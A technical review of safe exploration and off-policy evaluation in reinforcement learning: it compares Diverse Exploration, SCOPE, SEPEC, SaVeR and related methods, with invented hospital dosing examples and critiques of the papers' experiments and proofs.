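In 2018, Cohen and colleagues combined candidate generation, safety testing and data pooling in an algorithm called Diverse Exploration. They wanted to improve a policy quickly without running unsafe ones. They reasoned that a complex task usually has many policies that are about equally good but behave differently, so a learner can explore by running several good policies instead of adding random actions to one.

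### One iteration

In the Grid World experiment, the algorithm collects 40 trajectories in every iteration. In the first iteration, all 40 come from the starting policy. The algorithm puts one fifth of them, or 8, in a training set and the other 32 in a test set.

A learning algorithm then produces several candidates from the training set. The first candidate learns from all 8 trajectories. Each of the others learns from a bootstrap resample, made up of 8 draws with replacement from those trajectories. A resample contains only about five different trajectories on average, so the candidates learn from slightly different data and may choose different actions. The algorithm also mixes each candidate with an earlier behaviour policy to make the candidate easier to confirm.

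The safety test computes a t-test lower bound on each candidate's value from the 32 test trajectories, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests. The candidates that pass replace the current policies and share the next 40 trajectories as equally as possible, so three policies would run 13, 13 and 14 times. If none passes, the current policies run again. The algorithm splits each policy's new trajectories in the same proportions as before and adds them to the training and test sets, so the second iteration has 16 trajectories for training and 64 for testing.

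From then on, the algorithm resamples separately within each iteration's trajectories, because Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid resamples in which some iterations are missing. With 8 training trajectories per iteration, ordinary resampling would miss any given iteration at most about once in 3,000 resamples, so the main effect is to give each iteration an equal share. Individual policies can still be missing. If eight policies contributed one training trajectory each, each policy would be absent from 34% of the resamples.

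The algorithm has no step for withdrawing a policy that turns out to be bad. The returns from running a policy are direct evidence of its value, but the policy stays in the set until a new candidate passes the safety test. A hospital would want to add a check on those returns.

### A floor below the current policy's value

Cohen and colleagues suggest using the value of the starting policy or the previous one as the floor, but their algorithm sets it lower. It uses the t-test's lower bound on the average return of all test trajectories so far, calculated without importance weights.

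The difference is large when data are scarce. In the invented ward, 54 of 100 patients recovered under the doctors' policy, so the floor would be 0.457 instead of 0.54. The target policy had an estimated value of 0.62 and a lower bound of 0.455, so it narrowly fails with 100 patients. With the same proportions, it would pass with about 105 patients, compared with 415 for a fixed floor of 0.54. However, the test offers less protection, since a policy with a recovery rate eight percentage points below the doctors' would count as safe.

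The test is also lenient towards candidates that resemble the doctors' current policy. A candidate identical to that policy has a lower bound equal to the floor, because the two calculations are the same. A candidate that differs slightly but is equally good passes about half the time, whereas a test of the difference between the two policies would pass it about 5% of the time.

As the test set grows, the lower bound moves closer to the average, but the average still includes the weak policies from early iterations. Suppose the average return rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.65. The average over all iterations is then 0.55, so a new policy with a return of 0.56 would be above the lower bound, even though it would be clearly worse than the policies in use.

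### Results

Cohen and colleagues' baseline, which they call SPI (safe policy improvement), is the same algorithm with one candidate per iteration. It closely resembles the incremental algorithm of Thomas and colleagues that keeps its old test data, except that theirs has a fixed floor.

In Grid World, the agent moves from the bottom-left corner of a 4 × 4 board to the top-right corner and loses a point for every step. It can move up, down, left, right or diagonally up and to the right. The learning algorithm was CMA-ES, which tries random variations of a policy and shifts its search towards the better ones. Here it maximised the importance-sampling estimate directly.

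Over 50 runs, the diverse sets had a higher average return than the single policy from iteration 7 onwards, finishing at 0.73 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paired t-tests gave p < 0.001. These averages cover every trajectory collected, so they include any return lost to exploration.

Diverse Exploration confirmed an optimal policy after 16 iterations on average, and SPI after 22, a difference of 240 trajectories. In 5 of its 50 runs, SPI never found an optimal policy. If the average of 22 leaves those runs out, it understates the difference. But the five failures don't fully explain the gap in final returns. Even if all five had ended with a return of zero, the other 45 would have averaged only 0.72.

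The other two tasks were mountain car and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright. For these, Cohen and colleagues used fitted Q-iteration, which learns the value of each action from recorded steps. The table gives the total normalised return over the whole experiment, so a higher figure means faster improvement:

| Task | Baseline share in each candidate | One policy | Diverse set | Gain |
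|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid World | 0.3 | 605.0 | 675.6 | 11.7% |
| Mountain car | 0.9 | 362.0 | 381.3 | 5.3% |
| Acrobot | 0.9 | 417.1 | 430.1 | 3.1% |

The mixing may partly explain the smaller gains. Two candidates that are each 90% the same earlier policy can differ by at most 0.1 in total variation in any state, whereas a 30% share allows a difference of up to 0.7. If each new policy is mixed with the one it replaces, the starting policy still accounts for 35% of the action probabilities after ten successful iterations. Cohen and colleagues needed the high share because fitted Q-iteration does not maximise the importance-sampling estimate, so its candidates are harder to confirm. With smaller shares, the diverse sets still beat the single policy but took many more iterations. The tasks and the learning algorithm changed along with the share, so the table can't show how much each mattered.

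In Grid World, the diverse sets of policies also collected data with a higher joint entropy of states and actions, and Cohen and colleagues attribute the better returns to this variety. But a single random policy can have high entropy too, so the measure doesn't show how much the policies differed from each other.

In all three tasks, the share of policies that the test wrongly declared safe was well below 5%. This is encouraging, but the t-test tends to be strict with skewed weighted returns. The performance floor was also low, so the low error rate doesn't show that new policies were rarely worse than the ones they replaced.

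### More policies or more attempts?

The experiments lack an important control for the number of candidates tested. Diverse Exploration tests several candidates per iteration and SPI tests one, so Diverse Exploration has more chances to find a policy that passes, whether or not running several policies helps.

The extra attempts could greatly raise the chance that at least one candidate passes. Suppose a candidate's true value is one standard error above the floor. Tested alone at the 5% level, it passes 26% of the time. With ten such candidates and independent tests, at least one passes 45% of the time even under the strict Bonferroni correction, and more often under Benjamini-Hochberg. Tests on shared data are not independent, so the real advantage would probably be smaller. Cohen and colleagues do not say how many candidates they generated.

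A fairer comparison would generate and test the same number of candidates in both conditions, then run all those that pass in one condition and only one of them in the other. The theorems about an equal split compare a set with one randomly chosen confirmed policy, but the experiments do not. The experiments also measured returns and entropy, not the precision of off-policy evaluation, so they provide only indirect evidence that diverse data make new policies easier to evaluate.

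The 2019 follow-up with conjugate policies isolates the effect of diversity better, because Cohen and colleagues varied the number of policies while keeping the total amount of data fixed. But it had no safety test, so it doesn't show whether diverse data help candidate policies pass one.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when good policies are all alike, as in a chain of states with the goal at one end, where every good policy moves in the same direction. They say that Diverse Exploration will do no worse than SPI there, because it then behaves like SPI. This is true if the candidates are identical, since Benjamini-Hochberg passes ten identical candidates whenever it would pass one, but not if the resampled candidates are worse than the first. A first candidate with a p-value of 0.02 passes alone, but alongside nine candidates that have no chance of passing,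 it would need a p-value of 0.005.

### How much diversity resampling can supply

Bootstrap resampling makes candidates differ where the data leave the best action uncertain. This is sensible because trying another action there is informative and probably does little harm. But the differences fade as data accumulate. Suppose 12 of 20 training patients recovered with one treatment and 10 of 20 with another. The second treatment looks better in roughly a quarter of resamples, so some candidates will choose it. With 2,000 patients per treatment and the same recovery rates, this almost never happens, and all the candidates choose the first.

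Resampling also isn't designed to produce any particular kind of difference between candidates. It may produce ten that are nearly the same, and the safety test tends to pass those closest to the existing data. Nothing in the algorithm prevents the confirmed set from shrinking to a single policy.

Much of the diversity among Grid World's optimal policies may not show up in the data. The task has 64 optimal policies because two moves are equally good in six of the squares (2⁶ = 64). But all six squares lie off the diagonal, and the only shortest route from the start to the goal runs along it. If moves always succeed, all 64 policies therefore produce the same trajectory. Mixing with an earlier policy does sometimes take the agent into the six squares where the optimal policies differ, and policies that are good but not optimal can follow different routes. When Cohen and colleagues listed policies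 for this board, they also found that both the number of policies at a given level of quality and the variety among them fell as quality approached the optimum.

The three test tasks, one on four-by-four boards and two standard control problems, are also very different from hospital care. In each, the recorded state contains all the relevant information, the rules don't change, and the algorithm has every action probability, so the experiments avoid most of the problems that make safety tests difficult in real records.

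### Risk over many iterations

The 5% risk applies to each iteration, so it accumulates. If each iteration had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be 56% over 16 iterations and 68% over 22. The actual error rates were lower, but even a rate of 1% per iteration would give a 15% chance of at least one false pass over 16 iterations.

The algorithm also never discards its test data, so its guarantee has the same gap as that of the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues that keeps its test set. By iteration 16, earlier tests have used 480 of the 512 trajectories in the test set.

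*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for the whole learning process. In each episode, its algorithm, COPTIMIST, proposes the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on return. It then adds the lower bound for this policy to the lower bounds for all the policies that have already run. If the sum is at least a chosen fraction, say 90%, of what the baseline would have earned over the same number of episodes, the proposed policy runs. Otherwise the baseline runs. With probability 1−δ, the total return stays above the required level at every episode, so the probability of failure does not grow with the number of episodes.

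COPTIMIST pools the data with mixture weights and caps those weights to limit the variance. The proof requires a bound on how far any policy the algorithm might choose can diverge from the average of the policies already run. This bound may be very large for long trajectories.

The guarantee also covers only the running total, so good returns in earlier episodes can offset a bad policy later. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.5 per episode and returns can't be negative. After 100 episodes with lower bounds of 0.6, the total is at least 60, while the required level is 45. The algorithm could then run a policy it has no information about for 33 episodes, even if every return were zero, whereas Diverse Exploration would reject that policy. An online shop might accept 33 bad episodes, but in medicine the patients treated in them would get no benefit from the earlier successes.

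Kiyohara and colleagues also let earlier gains offset losses from later exploration. If the floor is 0.95 and the first policy averages 1.05, the lower bound for the second only has to exceed 0.85. Their method, DEPSUE, tests each policy using only records from the latest deployment. This avoids reusing test data from earlier deployments, but it discards older data and relies on a single behaviour policy, the arrangement Cohen and colleagues were trying to improve on.

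With more deployments, DEPSUE explored more but earned less reward. On the document-labelling data with the poorest logging policy, splitting the same total amount of data over five deployments instead of one raised the share of new actions from 9.1% to 10.8%. The value fell from 1.09 to 1.03 times that of the logging policy.

### Later work on generating diverse policies

Cohen and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by asking how best to generate diverse safe policies. They had suggested choosing, from a larger group, the subset with the greatest KL divergence between its members, but did not try it. A US patent on the method, *Framework and methods of diverse exploration for fast and safe policy improvement*, claims this version and another that adds conjugate policies to the procedure with separate training and test data. The patent describes the experiments from the 2018 and 2019 papers,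 but neither paper combined such a set with the safety test.

The order of selection and testing would matter. If the algorithm selects the most different candidates before the test, it will tend to pick those that are hardest to confirm. Selecting them afterwards avoids this but weakens the protection of Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false passes among all the candidates that pass. Suppose 20 candidates pass and one is substandard. If the algorithm keeps only the four most different and the substandard one is among them, the share of false passes rises from 5% to 25%. Bonferroni doesn't have this problem, because it limits the chance that any substandard candidate passes.

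The newer methods of Najib and colleagues (2024) and Shitanda and colleagues (2026) search for differences directly, but neither statistically tests a policy's value before running it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) supports the idea that varied data make later safe exploration easier. It studies agents that use data to learn a *safe set*, which restricts where they may explore. With too little initial data, the set can be so restrictive that the agent never leaves its starting state. More diverse data improved what the agent learned and let it explore further. The paper generates this data with unsupervised reinforcement learning, which finds distinct behaviours without anyone designing a dataset by hand. Training the exploring agent took more resources than running an existing controller, and more complex tasks will probably require more prior knowledge to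 keep exploration safe. A safe set limits which states an agent may visit, so it doesn't replace a test of the policy's expected return.

*SNPL* (2025) uses algorithmic stability to test many candidate policies without a strict data split or a correction over the whole candidate set. In experiments on real-world data, it detected policies that met the safety requirements more often than other approaches with the same guarantees, and it kept the error rate at the intended level. But it selects only one policy to run, and selecting a set would need a guarantee that covers every policy in it.

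## Designing one safe data-collection policy instead of a set

Running a diverse set of policies makes sense when nobody knows which policies will need evaluation later. An analyst who already knows the target policy can instead calculate which behaviour policy's data would give the most precise estimate of the target's value, considering only policies that are safe enough to run. Early research on this approach had no safety restriction, but several safe versions have appeared since 2022.

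### A better source of data than the target itself

Running a policy is rarely the most precise way to evaluate it. In an invented example with one decision, a target policy gives half the patients a high dose and half a low dose. The reward is always 10 for a high dose and 2 for a low dose, so the policy's value is 6. If the target policy collects the data, the variance of each patient's reward is 16. If a behaviour policy instead gives the high dose to five patients in six, the importance weights are 0.6 for a high-dose patient and 3 for a low-dose patient. The weighted reward is then 6 in both cases, so data from a single patient give the exact value.

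In general, for one decision in a given state, the variance per patient is

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)}\,\mathbb{E}[R^2|a]-V(\pi)^2,$$

and the behaviour policy that minimises it chooses each action in proportion to π(a)√E[R²|a]. It favours actions that the target takes often and actions with large rewards. Douglas and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 or 1, where E[R²|a] is simply the probability of success.

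The formula requires the expected rewards, but anyone who knew those could calculate the target policy's value without collecting data. In practice, the analyst estimates them from earlier records and gets an approximation to the best data-collection policy.

The gain can also be small. In the invented ward, the best behaviour policy would give the vasopressor to 64% of patients instead of the target's 60%, which cuts the variance by only 2%. If the target is deterministic, there is no gain, because only the action it takes contributes to the estimate, so the best behaviour policy is the target itself. The same holds at every step of a longer treatment.

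Hanna, Thomas and colleagues introduced a method for longer treatments in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation through Behavior Policy Search* (2017). They adjust the parameters θ of the behaviour policy by gradient descent on the variance. Differentiating the second moment of the weighted return gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_b[(wR)^2]=-\mathbb{E}_b\Bigl[(wR)^2\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln b_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Bigr].$$

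Each step therefore makes trajectories with large weighted returns more common, and their weights shrink as a result.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) lists several drawbacks of this search. The search needs complete trajectories that it collects as it runs, it can get stuck at poor solutions, and the best learning rate varied by a factor of up to 100,000 between tasks. It also has no safety limit, so nothing prevents it from running a harmful policy.

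### A cost limit at every step

Chen and colleagues' method, SCOPE (Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation), calculates the behaviour policy from existing logs. It requires the behaviour policy's expected cost to be at most 1 + ε times the target policy's. With ε = 0, collecting the data must be no more harmful on average than running the target policy.

In the dose example, suppose a high dose has a cost of 1 and a low dose has a cost of 0. The target's expected cost is then 0.5. The table shows the best behaviour policy for several limits. The last column is the number of patients needed times the cost per patient.

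| ε | Share given high dose | Cost per patient, relative to target | Variance | Total cost for the same precision, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 8.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0 | – |

With ε = 0, the best permitted policy is the target itself, so the calculation gives no improvement. This happens in any two-action problem where the more informative action also has the higher cost, because the only way to reduce cost is to take that action less often. If the low dose had the higher cost instead, the limit would have no effect, and the behaviour policy would be both safer and more precise than the target.

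A third action gives the behaviour policy more freedom to reduce variance. Suppose the target policy chooses equally among treatments A, B and C, which have rewards of 10, 10 and 2, and only A has a cost. With ε = 0, the behaviour policy can't give A to more than a third of patients, but it can shift patients from C to B. The best shares for A, B and C are 1/3, 5/9 and 1/9, which reduce the variance from 14.2 to 3.6 with no increase in cost.

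For a sequence of decisions, SCOPE works backwards from the last step. At each step t and in each state s it solves

$$\min_b\sum_a\frac{\pi_t(a|s)^2}{b(a|s)}\,m_t(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a b(a|s)\,q^c_t(s,a)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,v^c_t(s).$$

Here m is the mean square of the sum of the current reward and the weighted estimate of all later rewards. It replaces E[R²|a] in the one-step formula. The constraint compares expected costs from this step to the end. On the left, q^c is the expected cost of taking action a now and following the already calculated behaviour policy afterwards. On the right, v^c is the expected cost of following the target policy from the same state.

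Estimating m directly would require the variance of entire future trajectories. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a recursion that needs only separate recorded steps:

$$m_t(s,a)=2q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)-r(s,a)^2+\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a'|s')}{b_{t+1}(a'|s')}\,m_{t+1}(s',a')\right],$$

where q is the target's expected return after action a, and the average is over the next state s′ and the target's next action a′. The log can therefore consist of fragments from several unknown policies.

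Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, that its variance is no higher than with the target's own data, and that the total expected cost stays within the limit. The limit is stricter than that last result requires, because it applies in every state and not just on average. A hospital therefore couldn't offset extra harm to one recognisable group of patients by treating another group more gently. This protection is stronger than most of the conditions described earlier provide, but it doesn't extend to groups that the record doesn't distinguish.

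"Optimal" here means only that each step is optimal given the later steps, which use their cost allowance without regard to the earlier ones. A policy that accepted slightly more variance at the end to leave more room at the start might do better overall.

### Where the savings come from

The experiments used ε = 0, 30 target policies per task and 30 runs for each target. In grid worlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states and random rewards and costs, SCOPE's cost per run was 0.86 and 0.85 times the target's. The best earlier method, which calculates a behaviour policy from logs without a safety limit, cost 1.60 and 1.59 times as much as the target. To reach the precision of 1,000 runs of the target, SCOPE needed 51% to 53% less total cost. (The paper's text gives 57.5%, which doesn't match its table.)

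The other tasks were simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. All figures are relative to running the target, and "total cost" again means the cost of reaching the same precision:

| Task | Variance, SCOPE | Cost per run, SCOPE | Total cost, SCOPE | Variance, no limit | Cost per run, no limit | Total cost, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
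| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.52 | 0.82 |
| Double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.03 |

SCOPE thus reduced the cost by between 25.4% and 57.5%. In most tasks, each run cost only 4% to 12% less, so the saving came mainly from needing fewer runs. The safety limit reduced precision only slightly. Without it, the variance was somewhat lower, but in three of the five tasks each run cost so much more that running the target policy would have cost less.

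These tasks are easier than medicine. In the robot tasks, the cost was the size of the control signal, a measure that Chen and colleagues added. The behaviour policy controlled only one component of the robot's action, and an existing controller supplied the rest. In the grid tasks, rewards and costs were generated at random, so some informative actions would usually also have low costs. In a hospital, the treatments that doctors know least about may well be the risky ones, as in the two-dose example, and a strict limit would then leave much less to gain.

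Total cost is also the wrong measure in some settings. It suits a robot that runs only for the test, but patients need treatment anyway, so the relevant measure for them is the extra harm compared with the treatment they would otherwise have had.

### When the log is wrong or the target is unsafe

The proofs assume exact costs and rewards, but SCOPE estimates both from logs with fitted Q evaluation. An error that halves every cost does no harm because it halves both sides of the constraint, but an error about a single treatment can make the policy unsafe. Suppose treatment B in the three-treatment example is really as harmful as A, but the log happens to contain no cases of harm from it. SCOPE would still give B to 5/9 of patients. The true expected cost would be 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the target, so the policy would exceed its limit by a third even with ε = 0.

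The average costs in the experiments stayed below the target's in all seven settings. But each average covers 30 targets, so it doesn't show how often the new policy exceeded the limit for an individual target. A designer could also run one of the cost tests described earlier on the new policy.

Errors in the estimated rewards affect precision. If the reward for a low dose is estimated from the log as 0.2 instead of 2, the policy calculated without a cost limit gives the high dose to 98% of patients. The variance is then 40.5, about two and a half times the variance from data collected with the target policy. Douglas and colleagues, who study the one-decision case, find that using noisy reward predictions directly always increases the variance. They recommend shrinking each prediction towards the average over actions. In this example, shrinking halfway would lower the share of patients given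 the high dose to 74% and the variance to 1.6, although an improvement this large is partly luck.

A more basic problem is that the limit is relative to the target. That is reasonable if the alternative is to run the target anyway. But in most of the situations described so far, the target is a new policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe, so a policy that is no worse than the target could still be dangerous. The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' advice to run the target itself if the log is too small.

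A hospital could set the cost limit at the baseline policy's expected cost instead of the target's. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed limits can make the problem impossible to solve. Even where a solution exists, it may need far more data. If the baseline gives the high dose to 10% of patients and the behaviour policy may not exceed that rate, the variance in the two-dose example rises from 16 to 215. The evaluation then needs about 13 times as many patients as running the target, but none of them faces a higher expected cost than under current practice.

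### Comparing a target with the baseline

*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) mainly covers bandit problems, in which each case involves a single decision. Its method, SEPEC, estimates the difference in value between a target policy π and a baseline policy π₀. Safety is defined relative to the baseline, so the behaviour policy's expected reward must be at least 1 − ε times the baseline's.

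If nobody knows anything about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1, this requirement means that

$$b(a)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

If b took some action less often than this, it could fall below the floor, because that action might be the only one with any reward. So only a share ε of the probability is free to move. SEPEC distributes this share to minimise Σ(π(a) − π₀(a))²/b(a), a sum to which actions that π and π₀ take equally often contribute nothing. Wan and colleagues prove that the solution has the lowest worst-case variance among the permitted policies.

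They illustrate the objective with three actions, a baseline of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and a target of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both policies take the third action equally often, so records of it say nothing about the difference, and without a safety requirement the best choice is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Now let ε be 0.2. The requirement reserves (0.32, 0.08, 0.40), and SEPEC gives the free 0.20 to the second action:

| Behaviour policy | Probabilities | Σ(π − π₀)²/b |
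|---|---|---|
| Target or baseline alone | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) or (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 1.13 |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | (0.34, 0.16, 0.50) | 0.83 |
| SEPEC, rewards unknown | (0.32, 0.28, 0.40) | 0.60 |
| No safety requirement | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.36 |

The usual practice of mixing the target policy with the baseline is as safe as SEPEC here but less precise, because it puts part of its free probability on the uninformative third action.

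Earlier records can relax the requirement by providing a confidence region for the rewards. The policy b then has to meet the floor only for the sets of rewards in that region. This gives infinitely many conditions, so the algorithm starts with a few, solves the problem, adds the condition that the solution violates most, and repeats until none is violated. Suppose the records show that the three rewards lie between 0.4 and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.4 and 0.6. Even in the worst case, (0.5, 0.5, 0) then earns 0.45, and the floor is 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.41. The most precise policy is now allowed, which cuts the last column from 0.60 to 0.36. The old records therefore improve precision considerably by relaxing the safety requirement, even though they don't change the objective.

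In simulations with ten actions, 500 new records and 2,000 repetitions, SEPEC had lower errors than the mixture and another safe design, and almost no loss from safety violations. However, as printed, the experiment builds its confidence region from a prior centred on each action's true mean reward. With about ten noisy earlier records per action, that prior accounts for about 96% of the estimate. A real analyst would not know the true means, so the safety results are probably too favourable.

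### Falling back on the baseline

*SaVeR* (Safe Variance Reduction; Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) changes the behaviour policy as data arrive and doesn't use importance weights. For a single decision, it averages the recorded rewards for each action, multiplies each average by π(a), the target policy's probability of choosing that action, and adds the results. The best share of the data to collect from each action is then proportional to π(a)σ(a), where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the action's reward, so the noise in the rewards matters but their size doesn't. In the two-dose example, where rewards are fixed, one patient on each dose would be enough.

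For longer sequences the best share also takes account of what follows:

$$b(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,M(s')^2},$$

where P is the probability of the next state and M(s′) measures how much noise remains from there on. The formula is exact only if each state can be reached by a single route, and it requires the transition probabilities, which Mukherjee and colleagues assume the designer knows.

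Each policy has an expected safety value, where higher is safer. After every run, the sum of these values for all policies run so far must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total over the same number of runs. SaVeR tracks a budget, calculated by summing lower confidence bounds on the values so far and subtracting the required total. If the budget is negative, SaVeR runs the baseline. Otherwise, it explores during the first √K of K planned runs and uses its estimate of the best data-collection policy after that.

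The rule checks the budget before a run but doesn't account for how the run will change it. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.5 per run, α is 0.1, and the budget is exactly zero. A run with an expected value of zero leaves the total 0.45 short. Each baseline run then recovers only 0.05, so the total stays below the requirement until nine have run. Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by including the proposed policy's lower bound in its check before running the policy. But SaVeR's budget understates the true total, which gives some slack, and the constraint held in the simulations.

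#### Problems where safety has a permanent price

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some problems no safe method can collect data efficiently. Their example has three actions, which the target policy takes equally often. The baseline action has a safety value of 0.5, the second action 0.75, and the third 0. The third action also has the noisiest reward, with a variance of 0.25 against 0.001 for the others. Without a safety requirement, the best data-collection policy would take the third action 89% of the time. With α = 0.25, a safe policy can take it at most half the time, and only by using the second action to offset the third's low safety value.

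Mukherjee and colleagues call a method efficient if its excess error over the best unconstrained policy shrinks at roughly n^(−3/2), faster than the 1/n rate at which that policy's own error shrinks. In this example the excess shrinks only as 1/n. Recalculated with the stated variances, the best safe policy's mean squared error is about 1.7 times that of the unconstrained one for any n. (The printed proof treats the variances as standard deviations, but its conclusion still holds.) Evaluation is still possible, but it needs about 70% more data to reach the same error.

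They exclude such cases with a tractability condition. It starts from a simple budget. If a risky policy with safety value V⁻ has to run K times, and the baseline, with value V₀, fills the remaining runs, the requirement is met when

$$n\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{V^-}{V_0}\right).$$

If α is 0.1, a policy worth half as much as the baseline can make up at most a fifth of all runs. Mukherjee and colleagues then let K grow almost in proportion to n, and conclude that a large enough n makes the problem tractable. But their last step divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality. Once this is corrected, the condition sets a maximum on n instead of a minimum. A larger budget doesn't help, because the risky runs increase with it. The share of risky runs, multiplied by the fraction of value that each one loses, must be at most α. In the example, the ideal policy loses 86% of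 the baseline's safety value, far above the permitted 25%.

When the safe version of the ideal policy does well enough, SaVeR's excess error relative to that version shrinks at the faster rate, and Mukherjee and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. SaVeR had lower errors than SEPEC in simulations with 11 actions and with 30 actions from a film-rating dataset. In those simulations and in two small sequential tasks, it also did better than alternating between the target and baseline policies.

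SaVeR's data are less useful for other purposes. SaVeR always takes the action furthest behind its intended share, so its choices are deterministic given the past, and there are no action probabilities between 0 and 1 to use in ordinary importance weights. An analyst who later wants to evaluate another target policy would have to use averages or a model.

### Several known targets

A behaviour policy designed for one target policy can be a poor source of data for another. Douglas and colleagues give an example with two actions that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. For a target that takes them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the best behaviour policy takes the first action 96% of the time. For a target with probabilities (0.1, 0.9), it does so 25% of the time. This second behaviour policy also succeeds more often than its target, 30% of the time instead of 18%. Douglas and colleagues prove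 that a policy designed this way never earns less reward than its target, though it may earn less than the baseline.

If both targets need evaluating, the designer can add up their variances. For several targets with given weights or probabilities, the same formula leads to a behaviour policy with

$$b(a)\propto\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi(a)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[R^2|a]},$$

where the first average is over the targets. Douglas and colleagues call the result of averaging the squares a second-moment pseudo-target. It gives more weight than a plain average does to actions that a few targets take very often. In the example, it leads to a behaviour policy of (0.75, 0.25).

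This is the best single policy for plain importance sampling, but not always the best way to collect the data. The table gives the variance per record for each target:

| Source of data | Target (0.9, 0.1) | Target (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy designed for the first target | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| Policy designed for the second target | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| One shared policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half from each designed policy, precision weights (variances known) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

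Two specialised policies do better than the shared one here because the targets are so different. If the targets were (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the shared policy would do better, with a variance of 0.160 compared with 0.169 for the pair. A shared policy also needs only one safety test.

When a one-decision evaluation uses a doubly robust estimator with mixture weights and exact reward predictions, its variance depends on the behaviour policies only through their average. A single policy that takes each action half the time then gives a variance of 0.15 for both of the very different target policies, and no set of policies with the same average can give a lower one.

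*Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) also designs one behaviour policy for several targets, for longer treatments. Whether one policy is enough depends on how much of the trajectory so far it can use to choose actions. As with the dose policies earlier, a policy that randomises independently at every step leads to far larger weights than a set of policies that each keep to one style for a whole trajectory.

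A single policy could produce the same data as that set if it based each action on its own previous actions as well as the current state. It would choose at random at first, then mostly keep to the style it started with. SCOPE's policies depend only on the state and the time, so they can do this only if the state includes the treatment history. This restriction doesn't matter for a single target, but for several targets it excludes the behaviour that makes a set useful.

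### Unknown targets

Douglas and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, choosing uniformly among the actions minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards. Any other policy takes some action less often than uniform choice would, and the target policy might always take that action.

The best policy changes when the rewards are known. If the two actions have success rates of 90% and 10%, the policy with the smallest worst-case variance is again (0.75, 0.25). It reduces that variance from 0.99 under uniform choice to 0.39, and raises the success rate during collection from 50% to 70%.

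A safety requirement moves the policy away from uniform choice. Suppose the baseline always gives the first of five treatments, and SEPEC's rule applies with ε = 0.1 and no knowledge of the rewards. The other four treatments can then have a probability of only 0.025 each. The safety requirement therefore raises the largest second moment of the importance weight from 5 under uniform choice to 40.

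Using a set of policies doesn't remove the worst case either. With five treatments and ten decisions, there are about 9.8 million possible treatment sequences. Whichever policies the hospital runs, at least one sequence has a probability of no more than one in 9.8 million, and the target policy might always follow that sequence. Choosing a set therefore means assuming something about future target policies, even if the assumption is unstated.

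Such assumptions can greatly reduce the data needed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 10,000 items and a target policy that chooses equally among the ten best. A behaviour policy that chose among the ten items with the highest noisy estimates needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy of uniform choice with 100,000. But it never showed the other 9,990 items, so it would not cover any of the target's ten items that were missing from its own ten.
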